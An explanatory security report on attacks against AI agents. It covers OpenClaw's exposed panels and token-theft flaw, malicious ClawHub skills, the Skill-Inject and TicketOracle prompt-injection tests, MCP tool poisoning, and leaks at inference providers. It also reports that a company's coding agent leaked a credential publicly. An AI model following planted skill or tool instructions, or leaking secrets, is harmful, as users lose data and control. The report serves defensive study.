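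Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves when it changes important live systems. Given how badly its testers did, that advice makes sense only if it means a few deliberate checks. Some of its customers work this way. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, switches out of auto mode when a session touches live infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. Kai Zhou at Nuro, which makes self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but reads every comment Claude writes on a colleague's code before Claude sends it.

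On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the same three plans. In those apps, too, an automated check would replace the request to approve each action. The "Act without asking" setting in Claude's browser extension had already removed approvals there. Anthropic's published tests cover only Claude Code. Auto mode lets edits through unchecked partly because programmers can reverse most bad ones with version control, but there is no comparable way to undo a sent email. Evan Magnussen, who manages the platform engineers at the healthcare company Garner Health, had already configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people.

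## Self-installed agents and their add-ons

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people install themselves and leave running so they can give it orders from a chat app at any time. Like a coding agent, it can run commands on the computer where it is installed. Its creator, the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, first called it Clawdbot. According to *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a report by Censys, which maps what is connected to the internet, he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw by the end of that week. In less than a week, the number of copies visible online grew from about 1,000 to more than 21,000.

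*OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz's post for the security firm Bitsight, quotes Steinberger's own advice that "most non-techies should not install this", but many people evidently did.

### What OpenClaw may do by default

The gateway is the part of OpenClaw that runs permanently. It takes messages from apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, sends them to a language model the user has chosen, and carries out the actions the model proposes. The user manages it through a control panel, a web page that the gateway serves. The gateway holds the access keys for the model and every service the user connects, such as mail, a calendar or smart-home devices. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) adds that a typical installation lets the agent run shell commands, read and write files, and contact outside servers.

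OpenClaw's *Security trust model* confirms that the agent runs commands without approval prompts by default and calls this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". The project also closes reports of prompt injection unless the attack gets past some other control, such as a sandbox. It advises users to decide first who may message the agent, then what the agent may reach, and to "assume the model can be manipulated".

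That order makes sense for commands sent by chat. By October 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Security*, most chat channels answered an unknown sender with a pairing code and did not process the message. But a pairing code only controls who may give the agent commands. It doesn't screen the emails, web pages and add-ons that the agent reads for its owner, so protection against those depends on how much access the owner has given the agent.

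### Control panels on the open internet

On an ordinary computer, the gateway accepts connections only from that computer. Many users wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere, so they rented a cheap cloud server and opened the control panel to the internet. According to Cruz, the panel refused to work over an unencrypted connection from outside, and frustrated users got around this in two ways. Some put a relay program in front of the gateway, which then treated every visitor as a local user and could let them in without a password. Others turned off the check on the visitor's device, which left only a password or token, and OpenClaw accepted a single letter as either.

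Censys counted 21,639 exposed panels on 31 January by searching for the panel's page title. It searched only for the two older names, so it would have missed copies that already carried the new one. Cruz scanned OpenClaw's default port daily from 27 January to 8 February and found more than 30,000 distinct copies over the whole period, which is more than were online on any one day. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt et al., 2026) cites a later figure of 55,561 from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

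None of these figures is a count of unprotected agents. Censys found that most of the panels it saw still required a token. But Cruz quotes researchers whose decoy received its first probes within minutes of being set up, and some of those probes went straight to the gateway, bypassing the model. Later traffic seems to have been lighter, at least at a decoy described by the SANS Internet Storm Center, which logged 52 queries naming OpenClaw or other AI services between 10 March and 13 April.

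OpenClaw's safe default does not cover its container images, which are ready-packaged copies convenient for rented servers. These accept outside connections unless the user changes the setting. The documentation tells users to protect them with a password or token.

### Account takeover through a link

Keeping the panel off the internet did not protect people from CVE-2026-25253. OSV's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, explains the attack:

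1. The control panel took the address of its gateway from a parameter in the page's own web address and did not check it.
2. As soon as the page loaded, the panel connected to that address and sent the user's access token. If the link contained the attacker's address, the attacker received the token.
3. With the token, the attacker could connect to the victim's real gateway, change its safety settings and run commands on the machine.

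The attack worked even if the gateway accepted only local connections, because the victim's browser could connect locally and relay the attacker's requests. OpenClaw's fix makes the user confirm a new gateway address before the panel connects. Asking for confirmation is also one of the options described earlier for links that carry prompts.

The repaired version came out on 30 January, and the flaw was rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity (The Hacker News, 2026). The US government's record of the flaw, NVD's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), followed on 1 February. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* reported no confirmed widespread exploitation. Microsoft could repair Copilot for everyone on its own servers, but OpenClaw's users had to update their own copies. Cruz saw people still installing the program under the name Moltbot after the second renaming, and those copies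 presumably lacked the fix.

A later flaw involved how OpenClaw protected its settings. The agent can change some of its own configuration, and a list of forbidden changes was supposed to protect the rest. According to OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), version 2026.4.23 replaced that list with a short list of permitted changes and rejects everything else. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to start by allowing no access.

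### Why a skill is both software and instruction

OpenClaw's add-ons are called skills. A skill is a folder with a text file, SKILL.md, that explains in ordinary language how to do a task. The folder may also include scripts. Claude Code and other coding agents use the same format. An agent always has each skill's name and short description in its context, and loads the full text when a task seems to need it. People share OpenClaw skills through a public registry called ClawHub.

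*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) points out that a skill runs with the same privileges as the agent's owner, without a sandbox. OpenClaw also saved downloaded skills without checking a signature to verify who wrote them.

Installing a skill therefore resembles installing a program, even when the folder contains no code. Suppose a skill for writing invoices tells the agent to copy each finished invoice to an archive server. An antivirus program would find nothing in that instruction, and the agent has no obvious reason to refuse, because the user installed the skill so that the agent would follow it. The copying is a backup if the server belongs to the user's company and theft if it belongs to the skill's author. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *ClawHub Security Signals* that whether a skill deserves trust depends on its stated purpose,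 the access it asks for and the setting in which the agent uses it.

Defences that teach a model to treat email as data are little help with skills. They are based on the assumption that outside text should contain no instructions, but a skill consists almost entirely of instructions.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Koi (2026), the firm that found ShadowPrompt, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and classed 341 (12%) as malicious. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc, because they used nearly identical methods. By 16 February it had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, or about 8%. Bitdefender, a security firm cited by Unit 42, classed about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first weeks as malicious. Koi says one of its researchers confirmed every finding, but the firm sells protection against such add-ons.

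Most ClawHavoc skills were advertised as popular tools, such as cryptocurrency tools or YouTube summarizers. Their professional-looking instructions required installing a helper program first. On Windows this was a password-protected file, which kept automatic scanners from looking inside. On a Mac, the user or agent had to run a copied command, which installed a program that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. A person might hesitate before pasting an unknown command, but an agent that runs commands without prompts can run it without anyone reviewing it.

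Six other skills worked differently. Two contained real code for searching a betting market, plus a hidden line that gave an attacker control of the machine whenever someone ran a search. Another was a weather tool that sent out the file holding the agent's access keys.

Unit 42 found a subtler case, a skill that compared banks and brokers. It made the agent fetch a product list from the publisher's server before answering any financial question, then recommend those products through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time after installation. The skill did not need to break into anything, because the agent was giving financial advice the user had asked for.

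### The Skill-Inject tests

*SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents follow harmful instructions hidden in a skill. Its test set, published in February, contains 23 skills and 202 pairings of a planted instruction with an ordinary user task. In 76 pairings, no agent should ever follow the instruction, such as one to encrypt the user's files and delete the originals. The other 126 use instructions, like the invoice backup, that could be legitimate in some settings.

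The researchers ran OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, each in an isolated container. A separate language model examined the commands and files to judge whether the agent had carried out the planted instruction. The researchers also repeated the ambiguous cases with a company policy that forbade the action.

| Model | Clearly harmful | Ambiguous, no policy | Ambiguous, policy forbids it |
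|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 26.6% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 30.2% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 59.7% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 46.0% | 42.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 32.4% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 67.6% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 57.6% | 45.3% |

The figures are the share of attempts in which the agent followed the planted instructions. Haiku's low rates may partly reflect weaker ability, because in the ambiguous cases without a policy it completed only 65% of the users' own tasks, compared with 96% for Opus. Placing the harmful instruction in a script raised the average attack success rate from 53.7% to 62.8% for clearly harmful actions and from 53.8% to 71.8% for ambiguous ones. Agents often ran the script without reading it first.

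The policy helped GPT-5.2 and Opus a great deal and Gemini 3 Pro hardly at all. The test also favoured this defence, since each policy was written to match the planted instruction. A company can forbid uploads to unapproved servers, but it cannot write a rule for every trick in advance.

Screening skills before use, by asking models whether they would recommend them, did better. Opus recommended 97.1% of clean skills and 4.4% of skills with planted instructions, while the weakest screener, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, recommended 35.3% of skills with planted instructions. But when a company policy expressly approved the action, Opus recommended none of those skills, so it would also have blocked legitimate backups.

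All of these models have successors, which may resist planted instructions better, but the instructions tested were fairly simple, and nobody had adapted them to fool a particular screener. Schmotz and colleagues recommend giving each skill only the access it needs and checking authorisation before any action with outside effects, but did not test either measure.

### Tool servers and the Model Context Protocol

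Agents can also gain abilities through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents, which Anthropic published in 2024. A program called an MCP server offers the agent a list of tools, each with a name, a description in plain language and the inputs it needs. The agent's software adds these descriptions to the model's context. When the model proposes using a tool, the server does the work and returns the result. Because the format is shared, the same mail or database server can work with many agents.

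Tool descriptions pose the same problem as skills. Koc and colleagues note that agents may treat the descriptions as instructions, so a dishonest server can hide commands in them, an attack known as tool poisoning. Users seldom see these descriptions. In a "rug pull", the server's maker changes the tool after the user has approved it. In the Skill-Inject tests, attacks succeeded more often when the attacker also controlled the short description that the agent loads at the start, which suggests that this position is valuable to attackers.

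A server with no malicious code can also be the entry point for an attack. With GitHub's MCP server, the connector mentioned earlier as an example of the lethal trifecta, an attacker could file an issue (a comment or bug report) on someone's public project. The server passed it to the model when the owner asked an agent to review the project's issues. Inspecting the server's code would have turned up nothing malicious, because each function worked as intended. Giving the agent access to one project at a time would have kept the owner's private projects out of reach.

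### Vetting and whether it works

At first, ClawHub had no automated scanning and no signatures to show where a skill came from, according to *SoK* (2026). After the February reports, OpenClaw began using VirusTotal, a service that runs files through dozens of antivirus engines, to check published skills and re-check them daily. The project said this was "not a silver bullet". It also added ClawScan, an automated review that blocks skills it classifies as malicious, and in June it announced that NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, would examine all skills.

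Unit 42 found five harmful skills that were available at some point between February and May. One hid its malicious part at the start of a 22-megabyte file, and many scanners skip files that large. Another firm exposed that skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared three scanners on 67,453 skills. Only 468 skills were flagged by all three, and 82% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one. Of the 206 skills with a final verdict of malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. VirusTotal looks for known bad files, while SkillSpector looks for risky instructions and excessive access, so some disagreement is expected. The comparison cannot show which scanner was right, because a language model gave the final verdict after receiving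 the scanners' results.

In a smaller study, *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), two human annotators judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. They found 69 that deserved human review. After weighting the sample, the paper estimates that the scanners caught between 21.67% and 61.06% of such skills, so even the best missed about two in five. The sample came from 276 skills whose files exactly matched an archive from March, so it is a poor guide to newer ones. "Deserves review" is also a much broader category than malware.

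Scanners may also raise far too many alarms. In March ClawHub labelled 46.8% of its skills suspicious. Holzbauer and colleagues examined 2,887 flagged pairs, each made up of a skill and the GitHub project around it, from several sources. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious in context. That method works less well for skills uploaded to ClawHub without a public project, and a patient attacker could get past it by writing convincing documentation. Still, in Koc and colleagues' data, the final review rated 25,504 skills suspicious, more than a third of the catalogue. Users who see a warning that often will probably learn to ignore it, as they did with permission prompts.

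These studies measure how well the scanners sort skills. None of them shows how many infections the vetting prevented.

### Older stores and registries

Other add-on markets have had similar trouble. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant, which found that vetting was weak and that developers could change a skill's behaviour after approval. They also cite research on browser extension stores, where copycat extensions stayed available after they were discovered. Attackers have long published packages on npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python code, under likely misspellings of popular package names. Koi found 29 skills on ClawHub that misspelled the name of ClawHub's own tool in the same way.

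A malicious phone app that passes app store review still faces limits, because the phone keeps each app in its own sandbox and an app needs the user's permission to use the camera or contacts. An OpenClaw skill from ClawHub gets whatever access the agent has. A malicious package on a programmer's laptop can often use all of her files too, so Unit 42 overstates the difference between skills and packages when it says that language runtimes or containers often limit conventional malware. Skills are harder to vet than packages mainly because the harmful part can be a reasonable-looking sentence.

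Where a registry keeps its files also affects security. ClawHub stores the skills itself, but two other marketplaces, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, mostly list skills kept in other people's GitHub projects. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned projects that an attacker could take over, affecting 121 listed skills, one of which had been installed more than 1,000 times. Anyone who installed one of these skills after a takeover would get the attacker's version under a familiar name.

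### What users' choices change

Popularity is a weak guide to a skill's safety. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of ClawHub's listings had no stars or comments, while the top 10% received 47% of all downloads. Most skills therefore have no visible sign that anyone has examined them, and a high download count shows only that many people installed the skill. Schmotz and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a researcher planted a backdoor in the registry's most downloaded skill. Sometimes the user doesn't choose the skill at all, because when OpenClaw is unsure which one a request refers to, it searches ClawHub and takes the top result, according to *Beware of Agentic Botnets*.

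Each extra skill also adds to the risk. If someone had installed ten skills at random in mid-February, when Koi classed about 7.7% as malicious, the chance that at least one was malicious would have been 1 − 0.923^10, or about 55%. At the end of May, with 206 malicious verdicts among 67,453 skills, the same calculation gives about 3%. Neither number is a forecast, because real users do not choose at random and the May figure leaves out whatever the scanners missed. Users lose nothing by uninstalling a skill they tried only once.

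A bad skill can take more when the agent runs under the owner's main account, where it can reach saved browser passwords, the cryptocurrency wallet and the keys that log in to other machines. OpenClaw recommends a separate system user or machine for each group of people who trust one another, and the same separation protects a single owner's personal files. Cruz mentions people who bought a small computer just for the agent, which works as long as they don't then copy all their personal data onto it. A rented server also keeps the agent away from personal files, but the owner may be tempted to open the control panel to everyone.

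Isolating the agent does not protect a mailbox that the owner has connected to it. Giving the agent its own email address and forwarding only the messages it needs would be less convenient but much safer. Sharing the agent increases its exposure, because everyone who can message it can use all the access it has. In spring 2026, OpenClaw described its security model as meant for a single trusted user. The current version also allows a team whose members trust each other, but every member must still keep their own chat account secure.

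## Shared chats and secrets typed into prompts

Most of the cases so far required an outsider to get text or code into an AI product, but people can also lose private data when nobody has tampered with the product. In 2025, Google listed conversations that users of two chatbots had shared by link. In 2026, a security researcher put decoy passwords and keys into requests to AI services, and strangers used some of the decoys.

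### Share links that turned up in Google

ChatGPT's share button copies a conversation to a separate web page and gives the user its address. Anyone with the address can read the page without logging in. The copy stops at the last message written before sharing and leaves out the account holder's name.

The address of a shared chat contains a long random string, so nobody can realistically guess it. But search engines find pages by following links, so they may reach a shared chat once somebody posts its address in public. The product's maker can use a tag in the page to ask search engines to leave it out of their results. Without that tag, people who were never given the link may find the chat by searching.

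In the summer of 2025 OpenAI passed that decision to its users. The window that created the link had a checkbox, unticked by default, labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with smaller text below it that mentioned web searches. On 30 July the magazine Fast Company reported that a Google search limited to ChatGPT's share addresses returned nearly 4,500 conversations, some of them about health or relationships. The news site 404 Media later reported that a researcher had collected nearly 100,000. OpenAI removed the checkbox within about a day of the first report and began asking search engines to drop the pages. Dane Stuckey, its security chief, called the option a short-lived experiment that gave people too many chances to share things by accident. OpenAI had no control over copies that others had already made.

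Three weeks later Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Pressing Grok's share button published a page that search engines could list, without warning the user. Forbes found medical questions, uploaded files and at least one password among the pages.

| | ChatGPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| What made a chat searchable | The share button and a ticked box | The share button alone |
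| What the user was told | A label and a line of small print | Nothing about search engines |
| Chats found | Nearly 4,500, later nearly 100,000 | More than 370,000 |
| Response | Option removed, pages withdrawn from search | No reply to Forbes; no change announced at the time |

OpenAI's design was better because chats stayed out of Google unless the user ticked the checkbox. Some people still ticked it by mistake, probably because they had opened the window for another purpose. Someone who wants to send a chat to a friend may think "discoverable" means that the friend can open it. The counts don't show how many people made that mistake, because some users will have wanted their chats to be public. They also don't show which product exposed a larger share of its users' links, because neither company published how many links people had created.

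Keeping every shared page out of search results would have inconvenienced users very little, because a link sent to a friend would still work. Publishing a chat publicly could then be a separate command with its own name. OpenAI in effect made the first change by removing the option to have shared chats appear in search results.

### Two million requests with bait inside

People who share a chat at least know they are sharing something, but people who send a request to an AI model through another company's service often don't know who will handle it. An inference provider runs models on its own computers and charges for their use. Request brokers such as OpenRouter pass requests to many providers, so a programmer can use hundreds of models with one account. The provider may then pass the request to another company.

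From July to November, a team led by HD Moore, who created the break-in testing tool Metasploit and is now chief research officer at the industrial security firm Dragos, sent nearly two million requests to widely used AI services to see what happened to them along the way. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported three provider breaches, theft of prompts and ignored privacy settings. Each request carried a unique web link and decoy credentials, which Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* lists as a fake login and a real key to an empty account at AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Such decoys are called canary tokens. When a stranger tried the key, the researchers could tell which request that person had seen, and therefore which model and route it had taken.

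The team also mapped the routes by studying error messages that contained other companies' error messages and by watching which machines fetched a picture mentioned in a request. Under30CEO reports that the team found roughly 2,000 routes, hundreds of which included a system the researchers could not identify.

### Who used the bait

*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers had broken into at least three hosting providers, and that none knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dates to mid-July. In the largest, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tested some keys within hours, searched for more credentials, tried to add their own users to the account and made tens of thousands of requests to AWS. The same machines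 were processing real customers' requests, so Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

Other leaks required no break-in. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes a marketplace that sends each request to the lowest-priced reseller. A reseller that turns on logging can read and keep customers' prompts. Somebody then tried decoy logins on Dragos's test servers one at a time, from what looked like home internet connections. Dragos has not named the marketplace or linked it to OpenRouter.

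In the remaining finding, a Chinese AI company's systems opened the links in more than half of the requests sent to its models. They did so for about two-thirds of requests marked "no data collection" or Zero Data Retention, which is a promise not to routinely store prompts and answers once a request is finished. The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says* reports that Moore later identified the company as MiniMax. Links sent through several different providers were opened two to three days later from one connection in Singapore, but only when the request had gone to MiniMax's own cloud. No links were opened when other companies ran MiniMax's models on their own machines.

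One of those links appeared weeks later in a chat channel on Feishu, a Chinese workplace messaging service, and devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. BOL News' *Chinese AI firm MiniMax faces data security concerns* adds that the apparent collection of links stopped on 22 October. Moore's team then saw attempts to download private code that its requests had mentioned. Nobody has established who made those attempts or whether they succeeded.

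These signals vary in strength. A stranger has no innocent reason to log in with a stolen key. A visit to a link is weaker evidence, because companies routinely scan links for threats, as Microsoft's background service did with the documents in ReLeak. Dragos also recorded large US providers returning to fetch links after a request. The Feishu message is harder to explain as scanning, though an automatic alert to security staff could have produced it.

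### What the companies answered

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced on 22 November that the company had removed three providers and withdrawn the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints, each of which is a particular model served by a particular provider. It withdrew some of those labels only as a precaution. OpenRouter notified customers who might be affected and said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It is adapting Moore's method to continue such tests and is checking whether providers forward requests to third parties.

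OpenRouter did not name the three providers it removed. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names Together AI, Phala and Novita, but Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* points out that although these companies published disclosures, nothing ties those disclosures to the removals. Their accounts are more useful than knowing which providers OpenRouter removed, because each company lost control of the data in a different way.

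- Together AI had saved samples of customers' prompts for testing. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, explains that the company's AI coding agent put a credential for that private store into a public code project. An outsider used it to download the samples, which included five decoys planted by security researchers.
- Phala reported that an attacker had compromised a server handling requests for a DeepSeek model on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November. The dates fit Moore's largest breach, though he has not confirmed the match.
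- Novita had a routing error. From 28 May to 11 November it sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax itself.

Together AI's *Security event* (2026) describes the exposure of a subset of the prompts that customers submitted in June and July. A coding agent published a secret during ordinary work, the kind of overeager mistake that permission prompts are supposed to catch. No one has reported that a planted instruction was involved. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that an outsider with access to the samples then tested secrets found in them.

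MiniMax said on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from requests forwarded by other companies, stored them in logs and automatically opened some of them. It said it had since switched this off for the forwarding paths it had confirmed and deleted the stored links. It also said it had found no sign, in the requests it examined, that anyone outside had received prompts or answers. The automatic opening of links accounts for the visits from Singapore, and the two-day delay would be consistent with a program that processes links in batches. It doesn't account for the Feishu message or the attempted downloads, which MiniMax did not address in its statement. Customers would want the links deleted, but the deletion also removed a record that an independent investigator could have checked.

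Atlas Cloud, a US company that resells access to MiniMax's models, had chosen MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to keep customers' data from being processed in China. It has stopped forwarding requests to MiniMax and told customers to treat any secret they sent to three of its models as exposed.

### What three breaches can show

The experiment proves that leaks happened, because each key existed in only one request and nobody could have used it by coincidence. *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* rightly cautions that this doesn't mean all AI providers disclose conversations, and three breaches don't give a breach rate. Dividing the number of stolen keys by the two million requests produces a tiny figure that means little, because nearly all the keys in the largest breach were lost at one provider within a few short periods.

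The method also misses some thefts. If the team had spread its requests evenly over 2,000 routes and 140 days, each route would have received about seven a day, and an attacker who copied an hour of traffic on one route would have had only about a 26% chance of picking up any bait. The real requests were evidently less even, since a few windows yielded a couple of hundred keys, but the problem remains for quieter routes. The method also detects a theft only if the thief uses the bait. Someone who wanted source code or customer lists and ignored the passwords could have read thousands of decoys without Moore learning of it. For both reasons, the count of three is best read as a minimum.

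Dragos sells security services, so it gains from the attention. Its commercial interest matters less here than in some earlier cases because four companies named in the coverage have confirmed their own incidents.

### Cheap routes and promises nobody can check

Automatically sending each request to the cheapest seller can favour dishonest sellers. Suppose running a model costs every reseller $1.00 per million tokens. An honest reseller has to charge at least that. One who expects to make 10 cents from the secrets in those tokens can charge 95 cents and still profit, and the router will then send him the traffic. The customer doesn't choose him and may not learn his name. Moore's findings don't show that the marketplace's sellers set their prices this way, but such a design doesn't prevent it.

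A customer sets Zero Data Retention on a request to one company, and can't see whether the next company to handle the request honours it. Even a provider that honours the setting has to hold the text in memory while the model works on it, so an attacker on that machine can copy it. The setting is still worth having because it should prevent a leak of stored samples like Together AI's, provided that the company applies it to test data as well.

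OpenRouter's settings are easy to misread. Its API lets customers restrict a request to Zero Data Retention endpoints or exclude providers that may store data, but the default allows those providers. Turning off training in the account settings excludes only providers that train on prompts, so a request can still go to one that stores them. A secure default would exclude storage until the customer permitted it. That would mean fewer providers and probably higher bills, which is presumably why OpenRouter chose otherwise. Even that default could not have guaranteed privacy, because some of the leaks involved endpoints labeled Zero Data Retention. OpenRouter's decision to require validation before restoring the label is therefore the more important change.

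A filter that runs on the customer's computer can remove secrets before a prompt is sent, so it works regardless of what the companies that receive the prompt do. Many access keys follow a fixed pattern, so a simple program can find and replace them. Network Security Magazine notes that such a filter won't catch sensitive data that doesn't look like a key. It would miss an ordinary password, a private link or a paragraph about a merger. A filter run by the provider helps less because the text has already left the customer's computer.

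### How much people put into prompts

The best public measurements cover personal details better than credentials. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) analysed real conversations from people who let researchers collect their chats in return for free access to a chatbot. Personally identifiable information appeared in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. Paying customers who expect privacy may well write more freely than these users did. The researchers also found that software that looks for names and numbers misses a good deal of sensitive material, such as accounts of drug use or sexual preferences.

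The Dragos coverage doesn't include a comparable rate for passwords and keys. Together AI's stolen samples don't provide one either, because the five credentials that Faisal counts were decoys. However, the attackers searched stolen requests for credentials and tested them within hours, which suggests that real customers do sometimes send them.

Many of the secrets probably reach the provider without anyone typing them. A coding agent that fixes a database error will often read the project's configuration file, and everything it reads goes into the next request, so a programmer who only describes the error can send the database password too. Keeping passwords out of what she types, as nearly every report on the case advises, won't help her much. She would do better to follow Willison and Rehberger's advice to keep real credentials out of the agent's reach, and to give the project a test password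 with no access to anything important.

Moore recommends buying directly from a major model company for sensitive work, or choosing the provider by name when using a broker. Buying directly removes the middlemen, though the model company can still suffer a breach. Running a model at home or in the office removes the outside companies altogether, but the cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950. Dragos thinks running models locally makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work.

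Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that some of the decoy links drew visitors months after a single request. Deleting a chat or changing providers doesn't remove copies that others already have, but replacing an exposed key makes the copied one useless. Customers who have sent secrets through outside AI hosts since July can still replace their keys. They can also put a decoy from a free service among the files their agents read and treat any use of it as a break-in.

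## Which lessons of software security carry over

Some rules of software security apply to AI assistants unchanged, such as replacing a key that may have leaked. Others need adapting, and the most successful rule, keeping code separate from data, has no known equivalent inside a language model.

### Separate code from data

Many websites send commands to their databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's site looks up customers by a name typed into a form, and a careless programmer builds each command by joining fixed text to whatever the visitor typed. In an attack called SQL injection, a visitor adds characters with a special meaning in SQL to end the name early, and the database then treats the rest of the entry as part of the command. It might return every customer's record.

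A parameterised query sends the command and the name separately. The program first gives the database a command with a gap where the name belongs, and the database works out the command's structure before it receives the name. Nothing in the name can then change the command, so nobody has to recognise malicious names. David C puts the peak of SQL injection at around 2010, when few websites had dealt with it. After a decade of breaches, better defaults and methods made it rare.

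*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) argues that other old flaws followed the same course, with structural defenses succeeding where attempts to detect attacks had failed. Websites limited cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in someone else's page, largely by converting visitors' text so that browsers display it instead of running it. Buffer overflows became much harder to exploit once computers stopped running code from memory set aside for data.

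Prompt injection is hard to fix the way SQL injection is fixed, because SQL has a grammar and ordinary language does not. David C says that detecting attacks, training models to rank instructions and marking outside text all try to add a separation between instructions and data that the technology lacks. He worries that the comparison with SQL injection may lead experienced web developers to expect a complete fix. Narisetty and colleagues put the two flaws in one family, but this makes little practical difference, since they also want the controls outside the model.

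Parameterised queries can fail to protect even a database when a model writes the queries. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes chatbots that turn a visitor's question into SQL. A visitor can ask for the whole table of users, and the model writes a valid command to fetch it. Parameterisation doesn't help here because it protects the values inserted into a command, while the attacker influences the command itself. The paper recommends a read-only database account, a list of permitted tables, and a check on each query's structure before it runs.

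### Enforce limits outside the component that can be fooled

These recommendations apply another old idea, the reference monitor, which Narisetty and colleagues credit to Anderson. It is a part of the system that checks access requests against a policy. The system must call it for every access, and it must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.

Several earlier cases broke one of these rules. Atlas's limit on purchases was not checked every time, because it did not cover orders placed through Amazon's assistant. Code in Copilot's sandbox could remove the settings that confined it. A second language model that reviews an agent's commands may be useful, but engineers cannot verify it the way they can verify a short piece of code.

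Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested what happens when the limit is only a passage in the prompt. They built TicketOracle, a concert website with a chatbot whose one tool could fetch any web address. The computer that ran the website also ran administration pages for listing and deleting users. These pages accepted requests only from that computer, so the chatbot could open them but outsiders could not. Getting a server to make requests that the attacker cannot make directly is an old web attack called server-side request forgery, and it makes the chatbot a confused deputy.

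In four of the five scenarios, the attacker typed a request into the chat to make the chatbot probe the computer for running services, fetch user records, delete something, or do the same through a page that returned no reply. In the fifth, the attacker planted instructions in a concert review, and an innocent visitor then asked about that concert. The researchers tried each scenario ten times on seven models in April 2026. The table shows the successful attacks.

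| Model | Typed requests, ordinary prompt (of 40) | Planted review, ordinary prompt (of 10) | Planted review, hardened prompt (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hardened prompt listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. It stopped every typed attack on every model, but against the planted review it seemed to help GPT-oss and hurt Llama.

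That comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers also changed the attack. In the test of the hardened version, the review contained a fake notice that the list of permitted addresses had grown, so Llama's rise from 6 to 10 may reflect a better attack. The ten attempts also took place in one conversation, where earlier answers can influence later ones. Claude's refusals, for instance, got shorter as the requests repeated. The result is still a good argument against relying on a prompt, since the same instructions worked for six models and failed completely for the seventh.

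The stronger fix is to have the application build the address instead of the model. The chatbot supplies only a concert's identifier, which the application checks first. A planted review can then make the chatbot look up the wrong concert but not open the administration pages. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also recommend blocking the server's requests to internal addresses and requiring a login for administration. These are ordinary web engineering measures, and they are fairly easy to apply here because the chatbot does only one task.

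### Planning before reading

Researchers have designed agents that decide what to do before they read anything an outsider could have written. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The assistant first fixes a plan with two actions, reading the calendar and writing to the boss's address. Text planted in a calendar entry can't add a recipient or another action, but it can still change what the email says.

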